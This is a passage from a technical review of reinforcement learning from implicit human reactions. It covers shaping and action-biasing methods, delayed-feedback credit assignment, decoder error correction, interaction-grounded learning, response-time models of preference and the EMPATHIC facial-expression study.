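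This rule suits a decoder for reward. Action values already include future rewards, so an agent that adds them up counts the same reward many times. Suppose the agent is next to a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, and $\gamma=0.9$. Waiting for one step and then finishing has a value of 9. If the agent treats that 9 as a reward, waiting forever appears to have a value of $9/(1-0.9)=90$, so the agent never finishes. As shown earlier, advantages are safer if the person keeps judging against the same policy.

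Adding a term to a correct task reward can change which policy is optimal. One remedy is to reduce the term's weight, $\beta$, over time. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) multiplied $\beta$ by 0.98 after each episode, which left 13% of the original weight after 100 episodes.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, leaves the optimal policy unchanged without any fading. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and rewards the agent for moving to states with a higher potential:

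$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When the agent adds up these bonuses along a path of $T$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy. This also holds for an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials. The agent also can't accumulate shaping reward by going in circles. For example, without discounting, moving from a potential of 2 to a potential of 5 adds 3 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 3.

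A decoded state value is the natural choice of potential. If $\Phi$ equals $V^*$, the expected shaped reward of each action is its optimal advantage, which speeds up learning. If the decoder is wrong, learning may be slower, but the optimal policy doesn't change. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning when a task already has a reward, but it can't replace a hidden one. When $R$ is zero everywhere, all policies have the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping alone can't teach the task.

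### Changing action values or action choice

Many algorithms learn action values by comparing successive estimates. One of them, SARSA, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that the agent takes in the next state $s'$. A method called Q augmentation replaces $Q$ with $Q'=Q+\beta\hat H$ throughout. The gap between the target and the current estimate then becomes

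$$\delta=r+\beta\big[\gamma\hat H(s',a')-\hat H(s,a)\big]+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

The term in brackets has the form of a potential-based bonus, except that the potential depends on the action as well as the state. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, note that this is nearly equivalent to an existing method, look-ahead advice. This form suits a decoder for action values because, if $\hat H$ were exactly $Q^*$ and $\beta$ were 1, an agent that started with $Q=0$ would already act optimally.

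Action biasing uses $\hat H$ only when the agent chooses an action and leaves the updates alone:

$$a=\arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\beta\hat H(s,a)\big]$$

Control sharing is a cruder method in which the agent takes the action with the highest $\hat H$ with probability $\beta$ and otherwise chooses as usual. Both methods suit any target that ranks the actions within a state correctly, such as action value, advantage or optimality. One-step reward may rank them incorrectly, as in the earlier example, where it favours R over L. Decoder errors affect which actions the agent tries, but this effect fades as $\beta$ decays, and the agent still learns the value of those actions from the task reward.

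Action biasing can backfire if all action values start too high, a common way to encourage exploration. The agent tries the recommended action first and lowers its estimate of that action's value. The untried actions keep their inflated values and now look better. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a good policy needs at most about 120 steps, Knox and Stone found that most methods of combining human feedback with reward worked better when values started near −120 than at 0.

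They compared eight methods on that task over 500 episodes, with models of two trainers' key presses. Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run with both models, and potential-based shaping made the least difference. In Knox and Stone's follow-up, which added a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, action biasing and control sharing did best. Adding $\hat H$ to the reward had no significant effect on the new task. They concluded that influencing the choice of action is better than interfering with the updates.

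This is reasonable advice for key presses, but both tasks are simple, and the test of potential-based shaping wasn't very fair. The potential was the highest predicted feedback in each state. A TAMER model only has to rank the actions within a state, so its highest prediction may not show whether one state is better than another. A decoder trained to estimate state values might supply a better potential.

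An advantage decoder can also supply the feedback in COACH's update, which needs no action values.

### Choosing which experience to replay

Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. In prioritised replay, a standard technique, the agent picks stored step $i$ with a probability that depends on its priority $p_i$:

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\kappa}}{\sum_j p_j^{\kappa}}$$

If $\kappa=0$, all steps are equally likely to be replayed, and larger values of $\kappa$ favour high-priority steps more strongly. The priority is usually the size of the agent's last prediction error, but it could be the size of the decoded reaction, $|y_i|$, plus a small constant so that the agent sometimes replays steps that got no reaction. A decoded advantage would make a suitable priority because its size shows how much the action mattered, whether it was good or bad.

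Since the decoder affects only how often the agent replays a step, its errors mostly waste computation. But they can bias value estimates when outcomes are random. Suppose an action pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, but people react mainly to the wins, so the agent replays wins three times as often. It will estimate the action's value as 7.5 instead of 5. The usual correction is to weight each update in proportion to $1/P(i)$, where $P(i)$ is the probability of replaying step $i$.

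### Late reactions

All these methods require the agent to know which action a reaction refers to. TAMER deals with this by treating the delay as random. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds. If a reaction arrives at time $\tau$, an action that lasted from $u$ to $v$ receives the share

$$c=\int_{\tau-v}^{\tau-u}\rho(x)\,dx$$

This is the probability that the person was reacting to that action, and the shares of all recent actions add up to 1.

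For example, suppose each action lasts half a second and the delay is spread evenly over 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A reaction at 10.0 seconds must refer to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. The action from 9.0 to 9.5 covers 0.3 seconds of that interval, and so does the action from 9.5 to 10.0, so each gets half the credit. If the reaction comes at 10.2 seconds, the interval runs from 9.4 to 10.0, so the first action gets one sixth of the credit and the second gets five sixths.

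In Mountain Car, where the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone modeled the feedback delay as uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so three or four actions shared the credit for each key press. They assumed that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds, which excludes reactions that anticipate an event, such as a wince just before a crash. To include them, $\rho$ would have to cover negative delays, and the agent would have to wait for later actions before it could assign credit.

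There are different ways to use the shares. Suppose two actions each get half the credit for a key press worth 1. The original TAMER adjusts its model until the average of the two predictions is 1, so predictions of 2 and 0 would satisfy it. The version that Knox and Stone used in 2012 gives each action a label of 0.5 and adds its shares of any other presses, so several quick presses count as stronger feedback. Deep TAMER, a version with neural networks, pulls both predictions towards 1, and gives each error half the usual weight. Poole and Lee write its loss as

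$$\mathcal L=\sum_k c_k\,\big[h-\hat H(s_k,a_k)\big]^2$$

where $h$ is the feedback and $c_k$ is the share of action $k$.

For occasional reactions, Deep TAMER's rule seems the best fit for a decoder, because a decoded advantage of 1 shouldn't be split into two advantages of 0.5. The choice of rule matters less if the decoder produces an output at every step. Each action then receives shares of the outputs with weights that add up to 1, so the sum of those shares is a weighted average.

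The assumed delay can greatly affect performance. Poole and Lee report that when Deep TAMER's developers tested it on an Atari bowling game, a uniform distribution from 0.28 to 4 seconds worked well, while a gamma distribution with an average of 0.56 seconds did much worse. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces TAMER's use of a delay distribution to research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks. Judging an agent is a different task, and a facial expression may have a different lag from a key press, so measuring the delay for each kind of signal would be safer.

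COACH uses a fixed delay of $d$ steps and assigns feedback that arrives at step $t$ to action $a_{t-d}$. On the wheeled robot, the delay was six steps, or 0.2 seconds. In the example with half-second actions, a fixed delay of one step would assign the reaction at 10.0 seconds entirely to the action from 9.5 to 10.0, and would be correct half the time.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks. Their algorithm, Deep COACH, combines a fixed delay with an eligibility trace. It cuts the agent's experience into windows of up to ten steps, each of which ends with the action that received feedback. For every step in a window, in order, it updates the trace:

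$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a\mid s)}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{now}}(a\mid s)$$

It then multiplies the trace by the feedback, which is 1 or −1, and averages the result over 16 randomly chosen windows. With $\lambda=0.35$, the action before the last one has a weight of 35% and the one before that 12%, so earlier actions still get some credit if the fixed delay is too short. The ratio corrects for how much the policy's probability of choosing the action has changed since the action was taken.

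The ratio doesn't update the person's judgment, though. If feedback expresses the advantage, praise given early in training was relative to a worse policy. An outdated baseline cancels on average if the agent samples its actions from its policy, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action so that trainers can follow its behavior.

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH on two tasks in Minecraft, with two of the paper's authors as trainers. It learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room from fewer than 100 feedback signals in 10 to 15 minutes. They set the delay to one step, but the paper gives two inconsistent step lengths, a quarter of a second and just over a second. They also ran Deep TAMER with a delay spread over 0.2 to 2 seconds. On the patrol task, credit from successive signals overlapped, and the agent got stuck turning back and forth. The wide spread did harm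 here, although it helped in bowling, perhaps because the agent could quickly reverse its own turns.

### What decoder errors do

Even with the right action, the decoder may misread the reaction. Suppose it reports 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. It reports approval with probability $t$ after good steps and $f$ after bad ones. If the quality $q$ of a step is 1 when it is good and 0 when it is bad, the expected signal is

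$$\mathbb E[y]=tq+f(1-q)=f+(t-f)\,q$$

Errors therefore do two things. They multiply the quality by $t-f$, and they add a constant $f$ to every step.

With $t=0.7$ and $f=0.3$, good steps average 0.7 and bad ones 0.3. Good steps still rank higher, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the agent needs more reactions to tell them apart. It needs about 11 reactions to each of two actions for the gap between their averages to be twice its standard error. With $t=0.55$ and $f=0.45$, it needs about 200 to each. If $t$ is smaller than $f$, bad steps rank higher.

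The added $f$ acts like constant encouragement from a trainer and does no harm in TAMER, in action biasing or in COACH without a trace. It also cancels in potential-based shaping if the potential is zero where the task ends. But it matters when the agent adds up the signal and episodes differ in length. For example, 5 good steps total $5\times0.7=3.5$ and 20 bad steps total $20\times0.3=6.0$, so an agent that uses the signal as a reward without discounting would choose the 20 bad steps.

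Subtracting $f$ from every signal fixes this. The good episode now earns $5\times0.4=2.0$ and the bad one earns 0. Dividing by $t-f$ as well restores the original scale:

$$\hat q=\frac{y-f}{t-f}$$

A single report of approval becomes 1.75 and its absence becomes −0.75, but the average is 1 for good steps and 0 for bad ones. The correction needs a good estimate of $f$, which requires some reactions to steps whose quality the researchers already know. If they subtract 0.3 but the true $f$ is 0.35, each bad step still earns 0.05 on average, and more than 40 bad steps would earn more than the 5 good ones. Even with a perfect correction, an agent that sums such labels may still put off finishing the task.

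A single correction isn't enough if the error rates vary by state. Suppose $t=0.9$ and $f=0.6$ in one room, where the lighting makes people look as if they are smiling, and $t=0.5$ and $f=0.1$ in another. A bad action in the first room scores 0.6 on average, and a good action in the second scores 0.5. Subtracting the average $f$ of 0.35 leaves 0.25 and 0.15, so the bad action still looks better. An agent that maximises the sum of these scores would favour the first room regardless of how it acts there. The correction needs separate values $f(s)$ and $t(s)$ for each kind of state. Within each room, good actions still score higher than bad ones, so methods that only compare actions in the same state are unaffected. Those methods fail if the error rates depend on the action, for example because a clumsy mistake makes people laugh.

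Differences between people cause a similar problem when the agent pools their reactions. Suppose $t=0.9$ and $f=0.5$ for an expressive person, and $t=0.5$ and $f=0.1$ for a reserved one. If the expressive person sees only bad steps and the reserved one only good steps, both produce an average signal of 0.5, and the agent can't tell the steps apart. Subtracting each person's average works only if both watched equally good behaviour, because it also removes any real difference in what they saw. Otherwise, researchers need to estimate $t$ and $f$ for each person from reactions to steps of known quality.

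## Theory: recovering a hidden reward without labelled reactions

Labelled reactions, meaning reactions to steps of known quality, are not always available. A paralysed patient who can't speak or move has no way to confirm what a brain signal means, and a decoder that works today may fail next month because the sensors have shifted. Two approaches do without these labels. Interaction-grounded learning infers what a reaction means from the situation and the action that came before it. Research on response time interprets reactions using a psychological model of how people choose.

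### Learning the decoder and the policy together

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) divides the problem into separate rounds. In each round, the agent observes a context $x$, picks one of $K$ actions and observes a reaction $y$, such as a second of video or a brain recording. The reaction depends on a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, which the agent never observes. Actions don't affect later contexts, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead.

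For example, a robot sees someone at a workbench who needs exactly one of ten tools, and it hands over one of them. The person reacts with a facial expression, but the robot doesn't know whether a smile means that the tool was right or wrong.

The main assumption is conditional independence, which means that, given the reward, the reaction doesn't depend on the context or the action. The person would make the same range of faces after every right tool and another range after every wrong one, regardless of the tool or the job.

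This assumption ensures that a decoder makes the same errors for every policy. Let $\psi(y)$ be the decoder's output, between 0 and 1, and suppose it averages $t$ after right actions and $f$ after wrong ones. If policy $\pi$ chooses the right action with probability $V(\pi)$, its average decoded reward is $f+(t-f)V(\pi)$, as in the earlier discussion of decoder errors.

The agent can't just look for the policy and decoder that make this number largest, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every face would win. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the decoded reward of a policy that does badly, such as choosing at random:

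$$\mathcal L(\pi,\psi)=\big[V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big]\,(t-f)$$

The constant $f$ cancels, and a decoder that always outputs 1 now scores 0. But the product of two negative factors is positive, so the worst policy paired with a decoder that reads every face backwards also scores above zero. With ten tools, random choice is right 10% of the time, so the best policy with a perfect decoder scores $(1-0.1)\times1=0.9$, and the always-wrong policy with the reversed decoder scores $(0-0.1)\times(-1)=0.1$. The agent picks the pair with the higher score, which is the correct one. With two tools, both pairs score 0.5, so the agent can't tell which is correct.

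This is the same ambiguity as in the taxi example. What resolves it here is a fact about the task, namely that random actions usually fail. Formally, the best policy $\pi^\star$ and the best decoder must satisfy

$$\big[V(\pi^\star)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big]\,(t-f)\ \ge\ V(\pi_{\text{bad}})+\eta$$

for some $\eta>0$. Noisy reactions can violate this condition. If the best decoder has $t=0.55$ and $f=0.45$, the left side is 0.09 with ten tools, which is less than 0.1. The guarantee then no longer applies, although the correct pair might still win, since reversing that same decoder would score only 0.01.

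The learning algorithm, E2G, works as follows:

1. The agent takes a random action and stores the context, action and reaction.
2. It searches for the policy and decoder with the highest $\mathcal L$ on the stored rounds. To estimate how a policy would have done, it averages $K\psi(y)\pi(a\mid x)$, where the factor $K$ makes up for the fact that random choice picks each action only one time in $K$.
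3. It follows the resulting policy for a while, then returns to step 1. The stretches in step 3 get longer as data accumulate. At the start the agent skips them entirely, because with too little data it might settle on the reversed solution.

Xie and colleagues prove that over $T$ rounds, the total reward lost compared with the best policy grows no faster than about

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{t-f}+\frac{2K^2}{\eta^2}$$

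The second term is the loss from the initial random phase. After that phase, the bound on the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times as many rounds.

In the experiment, the context was an image of a handwritten digit and the action was a guess at the digit. The reaction was another handwritten image, a 1 after a correct guess and a 0 after a wrong one. After 60,000 random guesses, the learned policy was right 82.21% of the time, averaged over 16 trials. A learner trained on the actual reward reached 85.58%, and one trained on the correct digits reached 90.62%.

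Sorting the reactions into two clusters could have solved this problem more simply, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose a correct guess produces an image of a 3 and a wrong guess produces any other digit with equal probability. Under random guessing, all ten digits are equally common among the reactions, as they would be if 7 meant "correct" instead. The learner can tell which digit means "correct" only from how the reactions relate to the contexts and actions.

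The experiment was designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, so it shows only that the method works when they hold. Real reactions are messier. For example, Xie and colleagues mention that successive brain signals are correlated, and suggest removing such correlations statistically before learning starts. They also found it hard to optimise the policy and the decoder together, because the objective has several peaks.

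### Reactions to the context or the action

Suppose the person at the workbench smiles whenever the sun comes out and ignores the tools. The robot's actions don't affect the weather, so every policy gets the same number of smiles. If the decoder counts smiles, $\mathcal L$ is therefore zero for every policy. The robot learns nothing from the smiles, but they don't bias it towards a bad policy on average.

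The problem is worse if the context changes what a smile means. Suppose the person smiles at the right tool in the half of rounds when they are relaxed, and smiles wryly at the wrong tool in the other half, when they are in a hurry. A robot that always hands over the right tool gets a smile half the time. Random choice gets smiles at the same rate, $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9=0.5$, so the perfect robot scores 0. A robot that is right in relaxed rounds and wrong in hurried ones gets a smile every time and scores 0.5.

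People may also react to the action itself. If this person always laughs at the mallet and at nothing else, a robot that hands over the mallet every time scores $1-0.1=0.9$ with a decoder that counts laughter, the same as a perfect policy with a perfect decoder. In brain recordings, this problem is hard to avoid because the signal reflects what the person sees as well as what they think of it.

Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, handle this case by learning a separate decoder for each action. They still assume that the reaction doesn't depend on the context, given the action and the reward. Among rounds in which the robot handed over the mallet, faces then differ systematically only because the mallet was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The context also contains information about whether it was right, since a mallet suits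 some jobs and not others. For each action, the method therefore looks for a function $g$ of the context and a decoder $\psi$ of the reaction that vary together as much as possible:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(x),\psi(y)\big)=\rho(1-\rho)\,(g_1-g_0)\,(\psi_1-\psi_0)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of these rounds in which the action was right, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark averages over right and wrong rounds. The covariance is largest when both functions separate right rounds from wrong ones as well as possible.

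It is equally large if both functions are reversed, so the method again needs some knowledge of the task. For each action, it is enough to know whether some baseline policy is usually wrong or usually right when it takes that action. Suppose the mallet is usually the wrong choice when the agent picks at random. If the decoder outputs success in most of the rounds where the agent picked the mallet this way, the agent reverses the decoder. It can then use the decoded values as rewards and learn a policy in the ordinary way.

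Some such assumption is necessary. If the reaction only repeats the context and the action, the data are compatible with any reward function, so no algorithm can work out which one the person has in mind.

The researchers tested this on 271 classification data sets. The feedback consisted of the chosen action and the true reward, but the learner was not told which was which.

| Method | Accuracy, all 271 data sets | Accuracy, the 83 larger ones |
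|---|---|---|
| Learner that receives the reward | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| One decoder per action (2022) | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| One decoder for all actions (2021) | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| Always the same answer | 25.3% | 22.6% |

The 2021 method did worse than always giving the same answer, so breaking its assumption seriously harms performance. The 2022 method needs a lot of data, as expected, since it learns a separate decoder for each action.

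The team also simulated brain scans of a person who imagines a 7, 8 or 9, sees the computer's guess and judges whether it matches. The feedback mixed the brain's response to the displayed digit with its response to whether the guess matched. Over 666 trials with 1% noise, the 2022 method guessed 89.1% of the digits correctly, compared with 32.6% for the earlier one, about chance. With 10% noise, the 2022 method's accuracy fell to 64.3%. The simulator builds its signals from real brain data, but no one was reacting to a computer, so the result is only weak evidence of how well this would work with a patient.

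### People who express themselves differently

A single decoder won't fit both a person who smiles at success and one who frowns in concentration. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows the reaction to depend on the context, which includes who the user is. In exchange, it assumes that a given user expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the action, which excludes people who laugh at the action itself.

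Their method tries to guess the action from the context and the reaction. Given the reward, the reaction says nothing more about the action, so a reaction can help with the guess only through the reward. Suppose the robot picks among ten tools at random and a reserved person nods slightly at the right one. Each tool has a prior probability of 10%. After a nod, a program that has learned this person's habits can name the tool with certainty. Without a nod, each of the nine wrong tools has a probability of 11%. The method infers a nonzero reward if the reaction more than doubles the probability of the action taken:

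$$P(a\mid x,y)>2\,P(a\mid x)$$

The factor of 2 comes from the assumption that more than half of all random actions leave the user indifferent. By Bayes' rule, learning that the reward was zero then at most doubles the probability of any action. The derivation also assumes that a perfect decoder exists, so the same reaction from the same user never occurs with different rewards.

The rule detects that the user cared, but not whether they were pleased. In recommendation, dislike can be as rare as delight, and in the researchers' production data, a version that treated every nonzero reward as good sometimes maximised obviously negative signals. They therefore added a third reward value, −1, and a definitely negative signal, such as an angry emoji. This fix is sensible, but it requires researchers to know what at least one reaction means.

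In a simulation with 100 users and 100 feedback words, half the users used the words in the opposite sense from the other half, and the method correctly sorted both the users and the words into two groups. Another simulation used posts from the Facebook pages of five American news outlets. An algorithm that optimized for comments, as Facebook had once done to encourage "meaningful social interactions", increased dissatisfaction among the readers of three of the outlets. The three-reward method treated all five groups of readers about equally well. But the researchers had estimated readers' satisfaction from the posts' reaction counts, so the simulation doesn't show that actual readers would have been happier.

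The most realistic test used millions of interactions from an image recommendation service. The baseline was an existing system whose engineers had weighted each signal by hand. A value of 1 means the same number of responses as the baseline, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewards | 1.07 [1.00, 1.15] | 1.03 [0.99, 1.05] | 1.07 [0.75, 1.27] |
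| Two rewards | 1.01 [0.93, 1.09] | 0.95 [0.91, 0.99] | 1.34 [1.14, 1.56] |

These intervals support the statement beside Maghakian and colleagues' table that their method and the hand-made objective are equivalent, but not the claim in their discussion that their method outperforms it. Equivalence is still useful, since nobody had to design an objective for their method. The advantage over a policy trained only on clicks was clearer. On data from another period, relative dislikes were 0.92 with three rewards and 1.31 with clicks alone.

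The method had no performance guarantee. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a related algorithm with rewards of 0 and 1. With enough data, the algorithm's reward estimator is accurate for the best action and never too high for the others, so overestimation can't make a poor action look better than the best one.

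All of these methods treat each action separately, whereas a conversation or a robot's task takes several steps. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to episodes in which the reward and the reaction come only at the end. The reaction may depend on the user and on the final state, but not on how the agent got there. The agent first learns to reach each possible final state, then takes random actions there and learns to guess the action from the reaction. It uses the resulting decoder to train a policy for the whole episode.

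A new difficulty is that in some final states, every action is equally good or bad. For example, a chatbot may get stuck and produce useless answers whatever it does next. Reactions then carry no information about the action, and the agent can't tell whether the user is always pleased there or always annoyed. The designer must supply the value of such states, such as 0 for a generic "I don't know". The extra steps also require more data. After $T$ episodes, the bound on the average loss is proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with eight times as many for the single-step algorithm from 2024.

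In a simulated three-step task where 30% of users gave feedback with the opposite meaning, the policy earned an average reward of about 0.7 after 40,000 episodes, compared with a best possible reward of 0.729. In a second test, built from about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings, the agent asked one question and then made a booking. Its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong questions and bookings, and these may have been easier to avoid than real systems' mistakes.

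Of these experiments, only the one on the image service used reactions from people dealing with the agent, and it recorded clicks, likes and dislikes. It is an open question whether facial expressions come close enough to satisfying any of the independence assumptions. A grimace probably depends on the person, the situation and the action at once, and Maghakian and colleagues consider the problem intractable if feedback can depend on all three in arbitrary ways.

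### Response time as a measure of preference strength

When someone chooses between two options, their choice is explicit feedback, but they usually don't mean to teach anything by how long they take. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options seem about equal. Decision times are therefore useful when people nearly always make the same choice. For example, most visitors to an online shop skip most products, so another skip provides little information, but an immediate skip suggests more dislike than a hesitant one.

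The drift-diffusion model makes this precise. While a person thinks, evidence accumulates at an average rate $v$, the drift, with random noise on top. The drift is the difference in value between the two options, so it is large when the preference is strong. The person picks the first option when the evidence reaches an upper barrier at $a$ and the second when it reaches a lower barrier at $-a$ (here $a$ is a number, not an action). More cautious people have higher barriers. If the choice $c$ is 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and $D$ is the decision time, the averages are

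$$\mathbb E[c]=\tanh(av),\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av),\qquad \frac{\mathbb E[c]}{\mathbb E[D]}=\frac{v}{a}$$

With $v=0.5$ and $a=1$, the average choice is $\tanh(0.5)=0.462$, so the person picks the first option 73% of the time. The average decision time is $2\times0.462=0.924$. Dividing the average choice by the average decision time gives 0.5, the value of $v$.

| Drift $v$ (with $a=1$) | Picks the first option | Average choice | Average decision time | Ratio |
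|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.995 | 0.332 | 3 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.250 | 4 |

Distinguishing the last two rows by choices alone would take thousands of answers, but their average response times differ by a quarter. However, the ratio measures $v/a$ rather than $v$, so a more cautious person with $v=0.5$ and $a=2$ would have a ratio of 0.25, as if they cared half as much. This doesn't affect the ranking of one person's preferences, but it makes comparisons between people unreliable.

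*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the ratio of average choice to average decision time to find a person's favourite option in a limited time. The program computes this ratio for each pair of options, fits a linear model that predicts the ratios from the options' features, drops the options that look worst and asks about the rest.

The benefit grows with the strength of the preference. With $a=1$ and one repeated question, the paper's formulas imply that estimating from choices alone takes about 34 times as many answers for the same precision at $v=3$, but only about 18% more at $v=0.5$. Asking only about closely matched pairs would make choices more informative, but those pairs aren't known in advance, and people take longer to choose between them.

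The researchers tested the method on three data sets of real choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated further answers from it. In all three data sets, the program picked the wrong favourite less often when it used decision times. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, so the results don't show how much worse the method would do with real people who don't.

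Response time includes the time needed to take in the question as well as the time needed to decide. If this adds 0.3 to each decision time in the table above, the ratio for $v=3$ falls to 1.6 and that for $v=0.5$ to 0.38. The order stays the same, which may be why ignoring this delay made little difference in the simulations. But the order could change if some questions take longer to read than others, as they do when people compare texts. Distraction is also a problem, since someone who stops to answer a message halfway through a question will seem to have a weak preference.

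Averaging also requires several answers to the same question, and the data used to train language or image models often contain just one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get around this by predicting the average decision time $\tilde D$ from the features of the two options. The obvious next step is to fit $v$ so that $v\tilde D$ matches the choices, but any error in $\tilde D$ then goes straight into $v$. They therefore add a correction that uses a rough first estimate $\tilde v$, for example from choices alone. With $a=1$, the program minimises the average of

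$$\big[c-(D-\tilde D)\,\tilde v-v\tilde D\big]^2$$

With unlimited data, the solution for each pair is

$$v=\tilde v+\frac{\mathbb E[D]}{\tilde D}\,(v_0-\tilde v)$$

where $v_0$ is the true strength. If either $\tilde D$ or $\tilde v$ is exactly right, so is $v$, and otherwise their errors multiply. Suppose $v_0=0.5$, the predicted time is 10% too long and the first estimate is 10% too low, at 0.45. The simple method gives $0.5/1.1=0.455$, which is 9% too low, while the corrected one gives $0.45+0.05/1.1=0.495$, which is less than 1% too low.

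Sawarni and colleagues show that, for linear models, the error from learning with choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but adding response times makes that growth polynomial. Their method also outperformed both learning from choices alone and the uncorrected version in experiments with linear models, neural networks and preferences between images, though the data were at least partly synthetic.

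They assume that everyone has the same reward function, once the features account for differences between users. If the barrier is unknown but the same for everyone, the program learns $v/a$, which gives the same ranking as $v$. If barriers vary between people, pooling their answers will make hasty people appear to have strong preferences. Response times also don't show whether $v$ is a difference in reward or in optimal advantage, because the formula for choices has the same logistic form as the preference models that Knox and colleagues compared.

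## Recording faces while people watch an agent: the EMPATHIC experiment

Most of the evidence so far comes from key presses or simulations. Cui and colleagues tested their EMPATHIC framework on the facial expressions of people who had not been asked to teach the agent. As far as they knew, no earlier system had tried to learn from such people. In the earlier facial-expression studies they cite for contrast, participants knew their expressions were meant to teach the agent.

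### The Robotaxi game

Participants watched a yellow bus drive around an eight-by-eight grid. The bus earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock, and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. All other steps earned nothing. When the bus reached an object, the object disappeared, and another of the same kind appeared elsewhere two steps later.

The 17 participants were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20. They first practised driving the bus to learn the rules, then watched three episodes of 200 steps each. They started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 per episode to lease a vehicle. After each episode, the researchers added or removed chips according to the vehicle's score, and participants exchanged their chips for a gift card at the end. The leases used up the initial $12, so the final payment depended on how well the agents did. Participants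 also chose their vehicle, which the researchers hoped would make them care more about the result. Unknown to them, the choice changed only the vehicle's appearance. The researchers told participants that they were recording reactions for research, and did not mention teaching.

The bus followed a script and did not learn. The script picked one of three goals at random (passengers, roadblocks or parked cars) and took a short route to an object of that kind. It picked again after every hit, and at each step it also had a 10% chance of picking again early. Cui and colleagues included these changes of plan because they thought people would react when the bus violated their expectations. Observers saw a bus that seemed to know where it was going but often went for the wrong object.

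This setting is favourable for a decoder because the participants sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch their earnings rise and fall. Most people who use a robot are busy with something else.

### Can people read the faces?

Before training a decoder, six of the authors tried the task themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from every participant, with the video of the participant's face beside a map that showed plain colours in place of the objects. They then guessed which colour was worth 6, which −1 and which −5.

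The EMPATHIC experiment scored each guessed ranking of the three objects with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Three objects form three pairs, and $\tau$ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0. The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

The six authors averaged 0.209, meaning they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This was not significantly better than chance ($p=0.078$). The best author scored 0.569, or 78% of pairs, and was the only one to beat chance significantly after a correction for multiple tests. The others scored between −0.176 and 0.294. So the faces contain information about the rewards, but most people who tried to use it, including people who had designed the game, did little better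 than guessing.

The researchers listed seven gestures that had helped them: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Two of them then watched the videos without seeing the game and marked when each gesture began and ended. Nods tended to follow good events and frowns tended to follow bad ones, most often about 1.5 seconds later. Knox and Stone had assumed a much shorter delay, 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, for key presses in Mountain Car. Reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Roadblocks and parked cars produced very similar patterns, so a single gesture is weak evidence of whether the bus has lost $1 or $5.

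### Why smiles mislead

Smiles made up a large portion of the gestures but didn't correlate strongly with either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as positive feedback. Under the model of decoder errors described above, a signal that is about as common after good steps as after bad ones carries almost no information, so collecting more smiles would hardly have helped.

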